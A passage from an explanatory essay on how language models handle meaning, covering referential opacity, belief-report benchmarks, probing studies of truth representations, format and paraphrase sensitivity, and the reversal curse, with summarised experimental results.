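3. By compositionality, some function *f* gives the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the parts. So ⟦*l* Superman *r*⟧ = *f*(⟦*l*⟧, ⟦Superman⟧, ⟦*r*⟧) = *f*(⟦*l*⟧, ⟦Clark Kent⟧, ⟦*r*⟧) = ⟦*l* Clark Kent *r*⟧.
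4. But the frame is opaque, so the two reports differ in meaning. The supposition is therefore false.

A follower of Frege could reject the proof's first step by arguing that the names differ in sense even on their own. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. They follow the linguists Irene Heim and Angelika Kratzer, who take an expression's ordinary value to be what it refers to and let words such as "believes" switch that value to something finer-grained. So the theorem shows that reference alone can't be the fixed value a name contributes to every sentence, but it leaves open whether some finer-grained value could be.

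The theorem also doesn't show that models can't learn opacity. Strong transparency guarantees that a language can be emulated, but some languages without it can be emulated too. For example, if a language has finitely many expressions and contexts, the learner can list them all. Experiments are therefore needed to find out what real models learn.

### Models trained on an artificial logic

Wu and colleagues first trained two models from scratch on a language made of T (true), F (false), "and", "or", "not" and brackets. One was built like a small GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and the other like RoBERTa, which predicts hidden tokens. Each had about 87 million parameters. The training text was 819 million lines, each stating that two formulas have the same value, such as "(T and F) = (F or F)". No line stated a formula's value directly by equating it with a bare T or F.

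The team then changed the language so that values depended on context. The grammar stayed the same, but "(not T)" also turned every T in the neighbouring part of the formula into F, and "(not F)" turned every F there into T. For example, "(not T) or (T and T)" is true in ordinary logic but false under the new rule, because the last two Ts count as F.

To see what the models had learned, the team used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states. Given the states for two new formulas, a probe had to predict whether the formulas had the same value. One kind of probe used a simple summary of the states, and the other learned which tokens to weight more heavily. The team also tested the models directly by checking whether they gave the higher probability to whichever of T or F made an equation correct. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

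| Model | Method | Context-free language | Context-dependent language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | simple probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-2 design | weighted probe | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-2 design | direct test | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| RoBERTa design | simple probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa design | weighted probe | 63.8% | 49.7% |
| RoBERTa design | direct test | 95.4% | 50.4% |

Probes on untrained models scored about 50%, so the probes weren't solving the task by themselves. The GPT-2-style model had evidently learned to work out values from statements of equality alone, which seriously challenges the view that text can't teach meaning at all.

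Context dependence made the task harder for both models. The GPT-2-style model's fall to 82.5% overstates the effect, because one of the five probes failed completely, scoring about 50%, while the other four averaged about 91%. The new rule also lengthens the calculation for each formula, so some of the loss may come from that rather than from context dependence itself.

The success depended on unusually helpful training text. Whenever the data contained "*a* = *b*", the team also included "*b* = *a*", "*a* = *a*" and "*b* = *b*". When they left out the lines that equate a formula with itself, the simple probe performed no better than chance. Ordinary text isn't this systematic, and people rarely write that a thing is itself.

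### Lao and the official language of Laos

For the English test, Wu and colleagues used two pretrained models, GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and BERT-large (340 million). They paired a name with a description of the same thing and put both into the same sentence. "He speaks Lao" should count as equivalent to "He speaks the official language of Laos", but "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" should not count as equivalent to "She wants to meet the first person in space". The team illustrate the difference with an imagined neighbour who would like to have dinner with Gagarin but has no interest in space travellers and doesn't know that he is one.

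Most of the opaque sentences used "wants", "intends", "hopes", "begs", "preferred" or "suggested", and none used "believes". The transparent ones used verbs such as "starts" and "managed". The names and descriptions concerned languages, religions and capitals. The team kept only facts that the model could complete correctly, so that a gap in its knowledge, such as not knowing the official language of Laos, couldn't explain a failure.

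A probe on either model classified simple pairs with 100% accuracy. But it could do that by spotting the verb, since every pair with "wants" had the same label. The team therefore joined an opaque clause to a transparent one, so that both kinds of verb appeared in every sentence:

- Equivalent: "He speaks *Lao* and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "He speaks *the official language of Laos* and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin".
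- Not equivalent: "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet *Yuri Gagarin*" and "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet *the first person in space*".

Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large. The probe on GPT-2-XL labelled about 85% of pairs as equivalent, whether or not they were, and the probe on BERT-large about 71%. A second test, which used no probe, measured how similar each model's internal states were for the two sentences of a simple pair. The similarity did not differ reliably between opaque and transparent verbs.

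These results give no sign that either model represented opacity, but they are weak evidence that it didn't, because probes can miss information that a model represents. In the team's own logic experiment, the RoBERTa-style model picked the right value 95.4% of the time, yet the simple probe found nothing in its internal states. The two-clause task is also hard for a simple classifier, which has to work out from one summary of each sentence which clause changed and what kind of verb that clause contains.

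Some of the labels are debatable too. "She wants to speak the official language of Laos" can mean that she wants to speak whatever language has that status (the *de dicto* reading). It can also mean that she wants to speak Lao, which the speaker describes as the official language of Laos (the *de re* reading), and then the pair *is* equivalent. Wu and colleagues expect that people without training would also tend to call the opaque pairs equivalent, but they didn't test this.

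The team then trained the whole of each model on labelled pairs. Up to 10,000 examples made no difference, but with enough examples both models reached nearly 100%. They may have learned what opacity is, or found a shortcut that the second clause didn't block.

The test also leaves out pairs of names, which are harder to tell apart than a name and a description. Laos could have had a different official language, so "Lao" and "the official language of Laos" pick out different languages in some possible worlds, and a model that tracked intensions could tell them apart. But on Saul Kripke's influential account, a name picks out the same thing in every possible world where it picks out anything, so "Superman is a hero" and "Clark Kent is a hero" are true in exactly the same worlds. Only a hyperintensional distinction could separate what Lois believes from what she doesn't. Wu and colleagues avoided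 pairs of names partly for this reason and partly because such pairs are hard to collect.

### Confusing belief with fact

Several tests of newer models also use belief reports, but to measure a different failure. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13 tasks on the difference between fact, belief and knowledge. In one task, the user says "I believe that ...", followed by a claim, and then asks the model whether the user believes it. The right answer is always yes, even when the claim is false.

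An expanded study, published in November 2025, put 13,000 questions to 24 models. They included GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, according to Science Media Centre Spain. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*, reports that the newer models recognised 95% of false beliefs held by a third person but only 62.6% of those the user stated in the first person.

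None of this tests substitution, because the question repeats the user's claim word for word and a program that only compared strings would get every answer right. Treating "Superman" and "Clark Kent" as interchangeable everywhere would not lower a model's score on this task. A model could also fail the task despite understanding perfectly when swapping names changes the meaning.

Models seem to go wrong by checking whether the claim is true when they should report the belief. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave the task to ten instruction-tuned open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, with 18 ways of expressing a belief. Accuracy was 28 points higher for true claims than for false ones with "believe", and 50 points higher with "vaguely remember". In statements of the form "I am 80% confident that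 ...", raising the figure to 100% cut the five largest models' accuracy on false claims by 18 to 48 points.

With "seriously doubt", the gap reversed, and the models did about 14 points better on false claims than on true ones. This suggests they often judged whether the user's attitude was reasonable, since it is reasonable to doubt a falsehood.

The team read the models' reasoning with the help of another model. The models checked the claim in about 43% of the sampled replies. On false claims, these replies were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. To test whether checking caused the errors, the team added an instruction that either required or forbade it. The table gives accuracy on false claims, averaged over the ten models.

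| Expression | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

One added instruction removed more than half of the errors with the most common verbs. The models can therefore usually report a false belief, but they tend to answer a different question unless told not to. Hardly anyone asks "Do I believe that?" straight after saying that they do, so a model trained to be helpful understandably treats it as a more useful question. The remaining errors, about one in five even in the best rows, need another explanation.

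Other tests measure whether models can work out what someone believes from what that person has seen or heard. These are closer to the Superman case, because a reader has to remember what Lois hasn't been told to get her beliefs right. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports scores that require correct answers to every variant of a question. In 2023 the best model, GPT-4, scored 12.3. GPT-5.5 now scores 67.4, and Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also score above 60, compared with 87.5 for people.

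In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), only 34% of 41 open models were sensitive to what a character could be expected to know, and larger models were more sensitive. Both models and people were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks ..." than after "John looks in the ...", and the size of this effect in people fell within the range found in the models. "Thinks" often hints that the speaker disagrees, so responding to the wording is sensible here.

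### Are neural networks purely extensional?

Saba (2024) argues in *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* that no improvement of this kind will be enough, because neural networks are "purely extensional" and so can't cope with contexts in which two expressions for the same thing are not interchangeable. *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023) attributes this to networks dealing only in numerical values, and predicts that they "will always fail" to make the right inferences in such contexts.

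A language model takes in text as a string of tokens, and it represents "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain" as different lists of numbers because they are different strings. Those lists can encode a difference in sense as easily as a difference in reference. Nothing in the model's design forces it to treat the two expressions alike, so it has to learn from its training text that they refer to the same city.

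If anything, models distinguish too readily between expressions that refer to the same thing. In Ohmer and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 often gave the right atomic number when a question named an element and a wrong one when it gave the element's position in the periodic table. A purely extensional system would answer both questions the same way, and it would never change its answer between two paraphrases.

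*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) also points to this conclusion. It compares two tasks built on phrases such as "Amber's parent's friend". The extensional task is to name the person, and the intensional task is to write out the phrase's structure, such as friend(parent(amber)). People were better at naming the person. The title indicates that this is not the natural strength of language models. The intensional task tests the structure of a phrase, not substitution in belief reports, but naming the person should be the easier task for a purely extensional system.

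A more defensible version of Saba's claim is that networks register these differences but can't use them correctly. Kamath and Bradford (2023) offer some support for this version in *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?* They took a version of RoBERTa trained to resolve pronouns and gave it short texts such as "Mary believes that a dentist is singing. I met her." The dentist may exist only in Mary's beliefs, so "her" should tend to mean Mary. If the text instead begins "Mary sees a dentist singing", the dentist is real, and "her" could refer to either woman.

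RoBERTa favoured Mary more after verbs such as "believes" than after verbs such as "sees", and more with "a dentist" than with "that dentist". "That dentist" implies a real dentist whatever the verb, so the verb should have mattered much less there, but it mattered about as much as with "a dentist". Kamath and Bradford conclude that the model is sensitive to intensional verbs but doesn't capture how they interact with the rest of the sentence. The two kinds of verb also took different sentence structures, which may account for part of the effect.

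Saba's own evidence is a series of single examples, and they vary in quality. A good one starts from the statement that Mary taught her little brother that 7 + 9 = 16. The model inferred that she taught him that 7 + 9 = √256. This is clearly wrong, since a small child can learn the first without having heard of square roots. It is also a demanding case, because 16 and √256 are equal in every possible world, so even a model that tracked intensions in the possible-worlds sense could confuse them. (Saba uses "intension" more broadly, for all the properties of an expression, including how many operators it contains.)

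In other examples, Saba counts reasonable answers as errors. In one, John knows Clara, who is a talented teacher, and the model concludes that John knows a talented teacher. This follows even if, as Saba objects, John may not know that she is one, because knowing a person does not require knowing that fact about her. Similarly, if Mary told her friends something about Madrid, there is an ordinary sense in which she told them something about the capital of Spain, even if she does not know that it is the capital.

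One example mixes substitution with the failure that KaBLE measures, which is confusing belief with knowledge. Sara believes everything Galileo says, and the model concludes that she knows Mars rotates on its axis. Saba objects that Sara may not know that Mars is "the red planet", which is a point about substitution, and that believing something is not the same as knowing it.

Nobody seems to have published a substitution benchmark for models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how often the strongest current models make this mistake. They seem unlikely to make it every time, because they have become better at tracking what people have and haven't been told. Superman would be a poor test, because training data includes a great deal about what Lois Lane doesn't know. A better test would invent two names for one person, state whether a character knows that both names refer to the same person,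 and ask both what the character believes about each name and where each named person is. The model should treat the names alike in every question about location, but in questions about belief only when the character knows that they refer to the same person.

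## What happens inside the network when two wordings get different answers?

When rewording an input changes a model's answer, the model may have represented the information needed for the right answer correctly for one wording and garbled it for the other. Or it may have represented that information correctly both times and gone wrong in the readout, the step that turns it into an answer.

These explanations can't be completely separated. A network computes its answer from its internal states, the lists of numbers it keeps for each token at each layer. Apart from the effects of sampling and rounding, two prompts can get different answers only if some of the states that feed into the answer differ. The difference may be in the content that matters, or only in something that should have been irrelevant.

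*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gives a small example in which the number favoured by a model's internal state did not determine its answer. Llama-3.2-3B had to count a token that appeared 10 times. The researchers worded the instruction in five ways and checked which number the state favoured as it entered layer 26, near the end of the network. With the original instruction and a "how many" version, that number was 10 both times, but the model answered 14 to the original and 10 to the "how many" version. With a "tally" version, the number was 8, yet the model answered 10.

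### Reading and changing internal states

Researchers train probes to find out what a state contains, as they did when they found no sign of referential opacity in GPT-2-XL and BERT. A linear probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The weights define a direction, and moving the state along it raises the score. If true statements score high and false ones low, researchers call the direction a truth direction.

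Researchers often report a probe's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. A useless probe has an AUC of 0.5, a perfect one has 1, and one that gets every pair backwards has 0.

A high AUC shows that the states contain information that separates the two groups. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the probe detects the intended property rather than something correlated with it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports an experiment in which both problems appear. Six pretrained models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the texts well, but the models' answers often ranked them the wrong way round. A classifier that saw only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so the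 probes may have detected little more than vocabulary.

Researchers can use activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another, to test whether a model uses some information. Yoon and colleagues used it to trace the effect of "not". The copied state can create a combination that never occurs in normal use, and the model may respond to it in unusual ways.

### Where paraphrases converge

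If a model represents paraphrases alike, their states should become similar at some point. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, looked for this in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They used about 2,000 short English sentences, along with paraphrases, translations into six languages, and sentences that had the same grammatical pattern but another meaning:

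- original: "We must carefully observe the rules"
- paraphrase: "The rules must be followed with care"
- same pattern: "We can barely see the stars"

The team compared the nearest neighbours of each original sentence's state with those of its paraphrase. If two original sentences have neighbouring states, their paraphrases should too. The score is 1 when the nearest neighbours always match and 0 when the two sets are unrelated.

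Paraphrases had low similarity scores in the early layers and high scores in the central ones. The only clear drop after that was at the last layer, where the model prepares its next token. Translations followed much the same course. Sentences with the same grammatical pattern scored above 0.7 in every layer, so the layers where paraphrases were most alike still contained information about form.

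Acevedo and colleagues also averaged the states of each sentence's translations to isolate what the translations share, then removed this component from the English sentence's state. A sentence's paraphrase was among its three closest matches 85% of the time before the removal and 66% afterwards. Removing the component for grammar instead raised the figure from 85% to 90%.

This is good evidence that a large model brings paraphrases together, but it doesn't show how finely the model distinguishes similar meanings. Among 2,000 assorted sentences, a paraphrase may stand out because few others are about rules. The test had no close competitors, such as a sentence saying that we need *not* observe the rules. The team also didn't intervene while the model was generating text, so the results don't show whether this convergence makes answers more consistent.

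### Spaces and capital letters

Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, compared models' internal states with their answers when the format of a question changed but its words did not. They created eight formats by varying whether labels such as "Question:" were in full capitals, whether a space came before the label, and whether a space came after the colon. Across these formats, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its answer on 10% of a set of commonsense questions, and GPT-4o on 7%.

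In Llama's last layer, the states formed a separate cluster for each format, and a probe could identify the format with over 99% accuracy. The further apart the states were under two formats, the less often the answers matched. This correlation ranged from −0.31 to −0.64 across tasks and was usually strongest between layers 10 and 18 of 32.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the model fails to separate form from meaning. The clusters alone don't support this, because a model may need to register the format. In their published examples, the format also changed the reply the model had to give, for instance from a field named "Answer" to one named "ANSWER". The correlation in the middle layers is better evidence. But larger format changes came with both greater distances and more changed answers, so the distance could be a by-product of whatever changed the answer. The team didn't test this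 by moving the states closer together.

Training Llama on all eight formats didn't make its answers consistent across new formats. On familiar questions in 32 new formats, accuracy rose from 76% to 92%, but the share of questions with inconsistent answers also rose, from 18% to 21%.

### Negated statements that models judge backwards

Laubrock's experiment on negation gives the most detailed evidence about readout. It used 748 pairs of statements, each with a true statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and a false one that differed only in the country. Laubrock asked the models whether each statement was true or false and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word.

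The pretrained versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost everything. Accuracy would therefore have been close to 50% even if they had leaned slightly more towards "True" whenever a statement was true. To detect such differences, Laubrock used d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity from psychology:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

Here the AUC comes from the model's own preference for "True" over "False", and *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the preferences for true and false statements form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, and an AUC of 0.71 gives about 0.8. A negative d′ means the model leans towards "True" more for false statements than for true ones. With 748 pairs, the maximum d′ is 4.54.

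| Model | d′ of answers, pretrained | d′ of answers, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

(The pretrained Gemma models gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of only about 20% to 25%, so their figures are less reliable.)

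Probes trained on the negated statements reached 4.54 in all six pretrained models and at least 4.31 in the instruction-tuned ones. Laubrock concludes that every model had information about whether these statements were true, but that some pretrained models didn't use it in their answers until later training corrected this.

### Did the probes find truth?

A probe could get a perfect score on these statements even if the model's states held no trace of "not". Every statement in the set contains "not", so a statement is true exactly when the city isn't in the country. The probe only has to detect that mismatch and learn from its training labels to classify it as true. The perfect scores therefore show that the models had information about which cities are in which countries, but not that they had combined it with the negation.

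Laubrock's transfer test is more informative. It takes a direction learned from simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applies it unchanged to the negated ones. A direction that tracked truth should work on both, while one that tracked only whether the city and country match would get nearly every negated pair backwards.

In the pretrained models, d′ on this test was −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. Both values had the wrong sign, though the reversal was far from complete. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage of instruction tuning in which a model learns to imitate example replies, the values were +0.69 and +3.05. This suggests that fine-tuning changed what the states at the end of the prompt represented, as well as how the model used them.

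Such a reversal can also occur between layers of a single model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes separated true simple statements from false ones almost perfectly. But on negated statements, their AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they worked well only from the middle layers onward.

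Poulis and colleagues explain this with two directions. One tracks truth in general, while the other tracks truth in simple statements but gives the opposite result for negated ones. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. They were equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in later layers. The early layers seem to encode the link between Paris and France before the model has combined it with "not".

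A probe that gives reversed results is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost track of the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point and recommends testing one fixed direction across conditions alongside newly trained probes. For Laubrock's pretrained models, a probe trained on both simple and negated statements would be a fairer test, because it couldn't succeed just by detecting mismatches.

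Probes can also transfer to other logical changes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on single statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". Poulis and colleagues describe its results on simple logical transformations as strong.

### Where the repair took place

Fine-tuning leaves a model's architecture unchanged, so Laubrock could combine the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of another, a technique called model stitching. When the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the pretrained version and the rest from the fine-tuned one, the hybrid scored a d′ of 4.15 on 300 pairs, the maximum. With 12 pretrained layers, d′ fell to 1.33, and with 16 it fell to −0.94. OLMo 2 also kept the repair with 8 pretrained layers and lost it with 16.

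The weights responsible therefore lie mainly in layers 9 to 16. The upper layers alone were not enough, so fine-tuning must have changed more than the final choice of words.

Laubrock then copied states from the fine-tuned version into the pretrained one, at selected tokens and layers. For OLMo 2, the table shows how much of the improvement each transfer produced on 100 pairs. (The two sets of tokens can carry overlapping information, so the shares need not add up to 100%.)

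| Layer | Copying the statement's tokens | Copying the tokens after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

At layer 12, most of the repair was in the states for the statement itself, and the pretrained upper layers could use these new states without further training. So fine-tuning improved OLMo 2's representation of negated statements. This was also true when the statement came before the question, so knowing the task in advance can't explain the improvement.

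In Apertus, the statement's tokens transferred at most 23%, while the tokens after it (a short instruction and the cue "Answer:") transferred 96% at layer 10. This looks more like a change in readout, but by that layer the later tokens have already gathered information from the statement, so the experiment doesn't show which computation changed. In the two Gemma models, the statement's tokens transferred at most 19% in the smaller and 45% in the larger.

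The order of the statement and the question in the prompt mattered much more before fine-tuning. Putting the statement first lowered d′ from −0.88 to −2.13 in the pretrained Apertus and from 0.80 to −0.14 in the pretrained OLMo 2. After fine-tuning, Apertus scored the maximum and OLMo 2 scored about 3.4 with both orders.

Later training can also make a readout worse. On average, it made the models less able to tell human texts from AI texts. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 and Apertus included thousands of true-or-false tasks, but Laubrock found no examples of judging who wrote a text. When Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, the model judged other newspaper texts well (a d′ of 2.18) but ranked chat messages backwards (−0.58), even though probes could separate the chat messages about as well as before. The model seems to have learned to use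 signs of AI writing in news that are misleading in chat.

### Do internal directions depend on wording?

Some results suggest that a direction can stop separating internal states when the wording changes. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari then used a probe to tell the two versions apart by their internal states. Its AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions.

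This is compatible with Laubrock's results, because the probes had different tasks. Zolfaghari's direction separates two differently trained models, whereas Laubrock's separate true from false statements within one model. Fine-tuning leaves a trace whatever the data. In a control test, a probe distinguished two versions trained on data unrelated to honesty, with an AUC of about 0.99 or higher. Laubrock also trained new probes for the negated statements, while Zolfaghari applied the old direction to the paraphrases. Reusing an old direction failed in Laubrock's tests too.

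Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on surface phrasing, but wording may not have caused the fall. In four of the five models, the direction had an AUC above 0.99 on exam questions from MMLU, which are worded quite differently from the original questions. Replacing words with synonyms also lowered performance about as much as translating a question into another language and back (0.587 and 0.579 for Llama 3.1 8B). Zolfaghari acknowledges that the fine-tuned versions in the paraphrase test may have had different settings from those in the main experiment. Such a difference could explain why the drop was similar for every kind of paraphrase.

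A probe trained on the original statements may do badly on altered ones only because the direction it learned no longer fits. Training a new probe on each altered set rules this out, so if the new probe also does badly, the information has become harder to extract. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, did this for ten models with up to 70 billion parameters. They added typos and stray punctuation, inverted the word order in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish.

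For Llama 3.1 8B, probes on simple unaltered statements had an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as typos, punctuation or word order made the text less predictable to the model. Translation lowered it more sharply, although the translated text was about as predictable as the original. This drop is compatible with the convergence of translations in DeepSeek-V3, because a model can represent a French sentence much like its English original and still represent its truth less clearly.

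Typos can make a name unrecognisable, and machine translation can introduce errors, so sensitivity to wording may not explain all of the loss. Haller and colleagues didn't test ordinary paraphrases because they considered it hard to generate ones that keep the meaning but are unfamiliar enough to the model. They found that negation did not harm one type of probe, and took this as a sign that the representations are robust to negation. But a new probe trained only on negated statements can succeed by reversing its labels, as in Laubrock's experiment.

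## Why does wording matter to a system trained to predict text?

Wording helps a model trained to predict the next token because it is evidence of what kind of text the model is continuing. "Myocardial infarction" is more likely than "heart attack" to come from a medical text, and medical texts continue differently from family letters, so a model that ignored the difference in wording would predict worse.

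Good prediction can even require a different answer. Suppose a text asks what share of their brains people use. Reference works give the right answer (all of it) 95% of the time, and casual posts give it 30% of the time and otherwise repeat the myth that the figure is 10%. (These numbers are invented.) A model can't be sure which kind of text it is continuing, so its best prediction is an average:

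P(answer | wording) = sum over kinds of text of P(kind | wording) × P(answer | kind)

In this example, reference works give the right answer 95% of the time and other sources give it 30% of the time. If a formal wording comes from a reference work 90% of the time, the right answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885. If a casual wording comes from one only 20% of the time, the probability is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.43, and the myth becomes the most probable answer. The model changes its answer even though it predicts the text correctly in both cases.

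This explanation applies only where writers disagree, as they do about popular misconceptions. Presumably nobody writes that the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw was native to Madagascar, so when BERT-large completed a sentence that way, it was predicting badly.

The explanation also doesn't justify inconsistent answers from an assistant, because someone who asks for a fact wants the fact, not whatever usually follows a question phrased that way. Casual wording may call for a plainer reply, but the correct answer about how much of the brain people use stays the same. If the assistant still gives the myth to people who ask casually, that tendency came from pretraining, and instruction tuning has failed to remove it.

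### Common wordings and rare ones

The training objective also suggests that models should do better with common word sequences than with rare ones. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 decoded messages written in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. The cipher determines the right answer in both cases, so the likelihood of the message shouldn't affect accuracy.

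Bayes' rule shows why it might:

P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message)

When a system applies the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every message except the right one, so the second factor makes no difference. A system that is unsure of a few letters still has several candidate messages, and it tends to choose the most ordinary one.

This result concerns the probability of the answer, whereas rewording a question changes the probability of the input. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the study behind the cipher test, examines the two separately and reports that their effects differ, so evidence about one can't replace evidence about the other.

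Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) tested language models on a cleaned-up version of ParaRel, the benchmark of reworded sentences with a blank to fill, in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models*. Some of the benchmark's patterns produce awkward English, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and these patterns affected the consistency of every model tested, including LLaMA models with up to 65 billion parameters. Srikanth and colleagues suggest a similar reason to distrust machine-written paraphrases. Text generators tend to produce common word sequences, so they are unlikely to turn "the man spraying the car with soap" into "servicemen sprinkling the automobile with soap". This common wording may contribute to RoBERTa's greater consistency on machine-written paraphrases, although their closeness to the original sentences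 could also explain it.

When two wordings are both fluent, the more familiar one may have only a very small advantage. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked about each fact in words close to the Wikipedia text, which the models had probably seen in training, and again in a more natural phrasing. None of 104 comparisons showed a significant difference in performance. The comparisons used overall scores, so some answers could still have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The test also didn't include strange or clumsy questions, where a frequency effect would be easiest to find.

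### "A is B" and "B is A"

If familiarity with a particular phrasing isn't the main problem, a model might still learn a fact in a form that only some questions can reach. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested this with invented celebrities, whom no model could have known about beforehand:

1. GPT-4 wrote names and descriptions, which the team combined into facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'".
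2. The team trained GPT-3, a pretrained model, on 30 facts with the name first and 30 others with the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order.
3. The training text also stated a third set of facts in both orders, to help the model learn that such facts are reversible.
4. The team then asked new questions about the first two sets, in both directions.

Each description was meant to fit exactly one person, so the fact is the same in either order. The table shows how often the largest version of GPT-3 gave the right answer.

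| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models, other training settings and a dataset of 40,000 documents didn't help.

GPT-4 can easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in its prompt, so the reversal curse isn't a failure to understand the inference. A model might also have learned the reversed fact without producing it, because it is trained to predict what people write rather than what is true. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge this, but they point out that people often state a fact in both orders. The reversal curse is therefore a failure of prediction as well as logic, since a good predictor should assign "B is A" a higher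 probability after learning "A is B".

The team found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent (for example, Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer) 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

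### Why the reverse has to be learned separately

Training a left-to-right model on "A is B" teaches it to predict B after A, but doesn't train it to predict A after B, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains. A different training objective gives a different result. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

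In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (April 2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry investigated which part of training lets models answer reversed questions. Ordinary next-token training left Gemma 3 4B near 0% on these questions. They then hid words in each fact and trained models to restore them. On the invented celebrities, this raised BERT-large to 86.4% and Gemma to 45.0%, but both scores fell to 0% when they never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for. The models had to practise producing that name as well as see it with the rest of the fact.

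Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear probe couldn't find a consistent relation between them. They interpret this as a sign that the models store the two directions separately. But they took the states just before the model answered, and the answers were different words, so the states could be far apart even if both drew on a single stored fact.

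Producing A does not have to mean producing it *from B*. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small instruction-tuned model, on 100 made-up couples. After learning only that Alice's husband is Bob, the model almost never answered that Bob's wife is Alice. The team then added lines that give no new information about the couple:

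- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice."
- "The name of Bob is Bob."

With these lines, and six copies of each original fact, accuracy on the reversed question rose to about 50%. When the team replaced the first line with "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reverse. Both lines are trivially true, given that Alice is married, but only the one that helped gives the model practice in answering a "wife of" question with "Alice".

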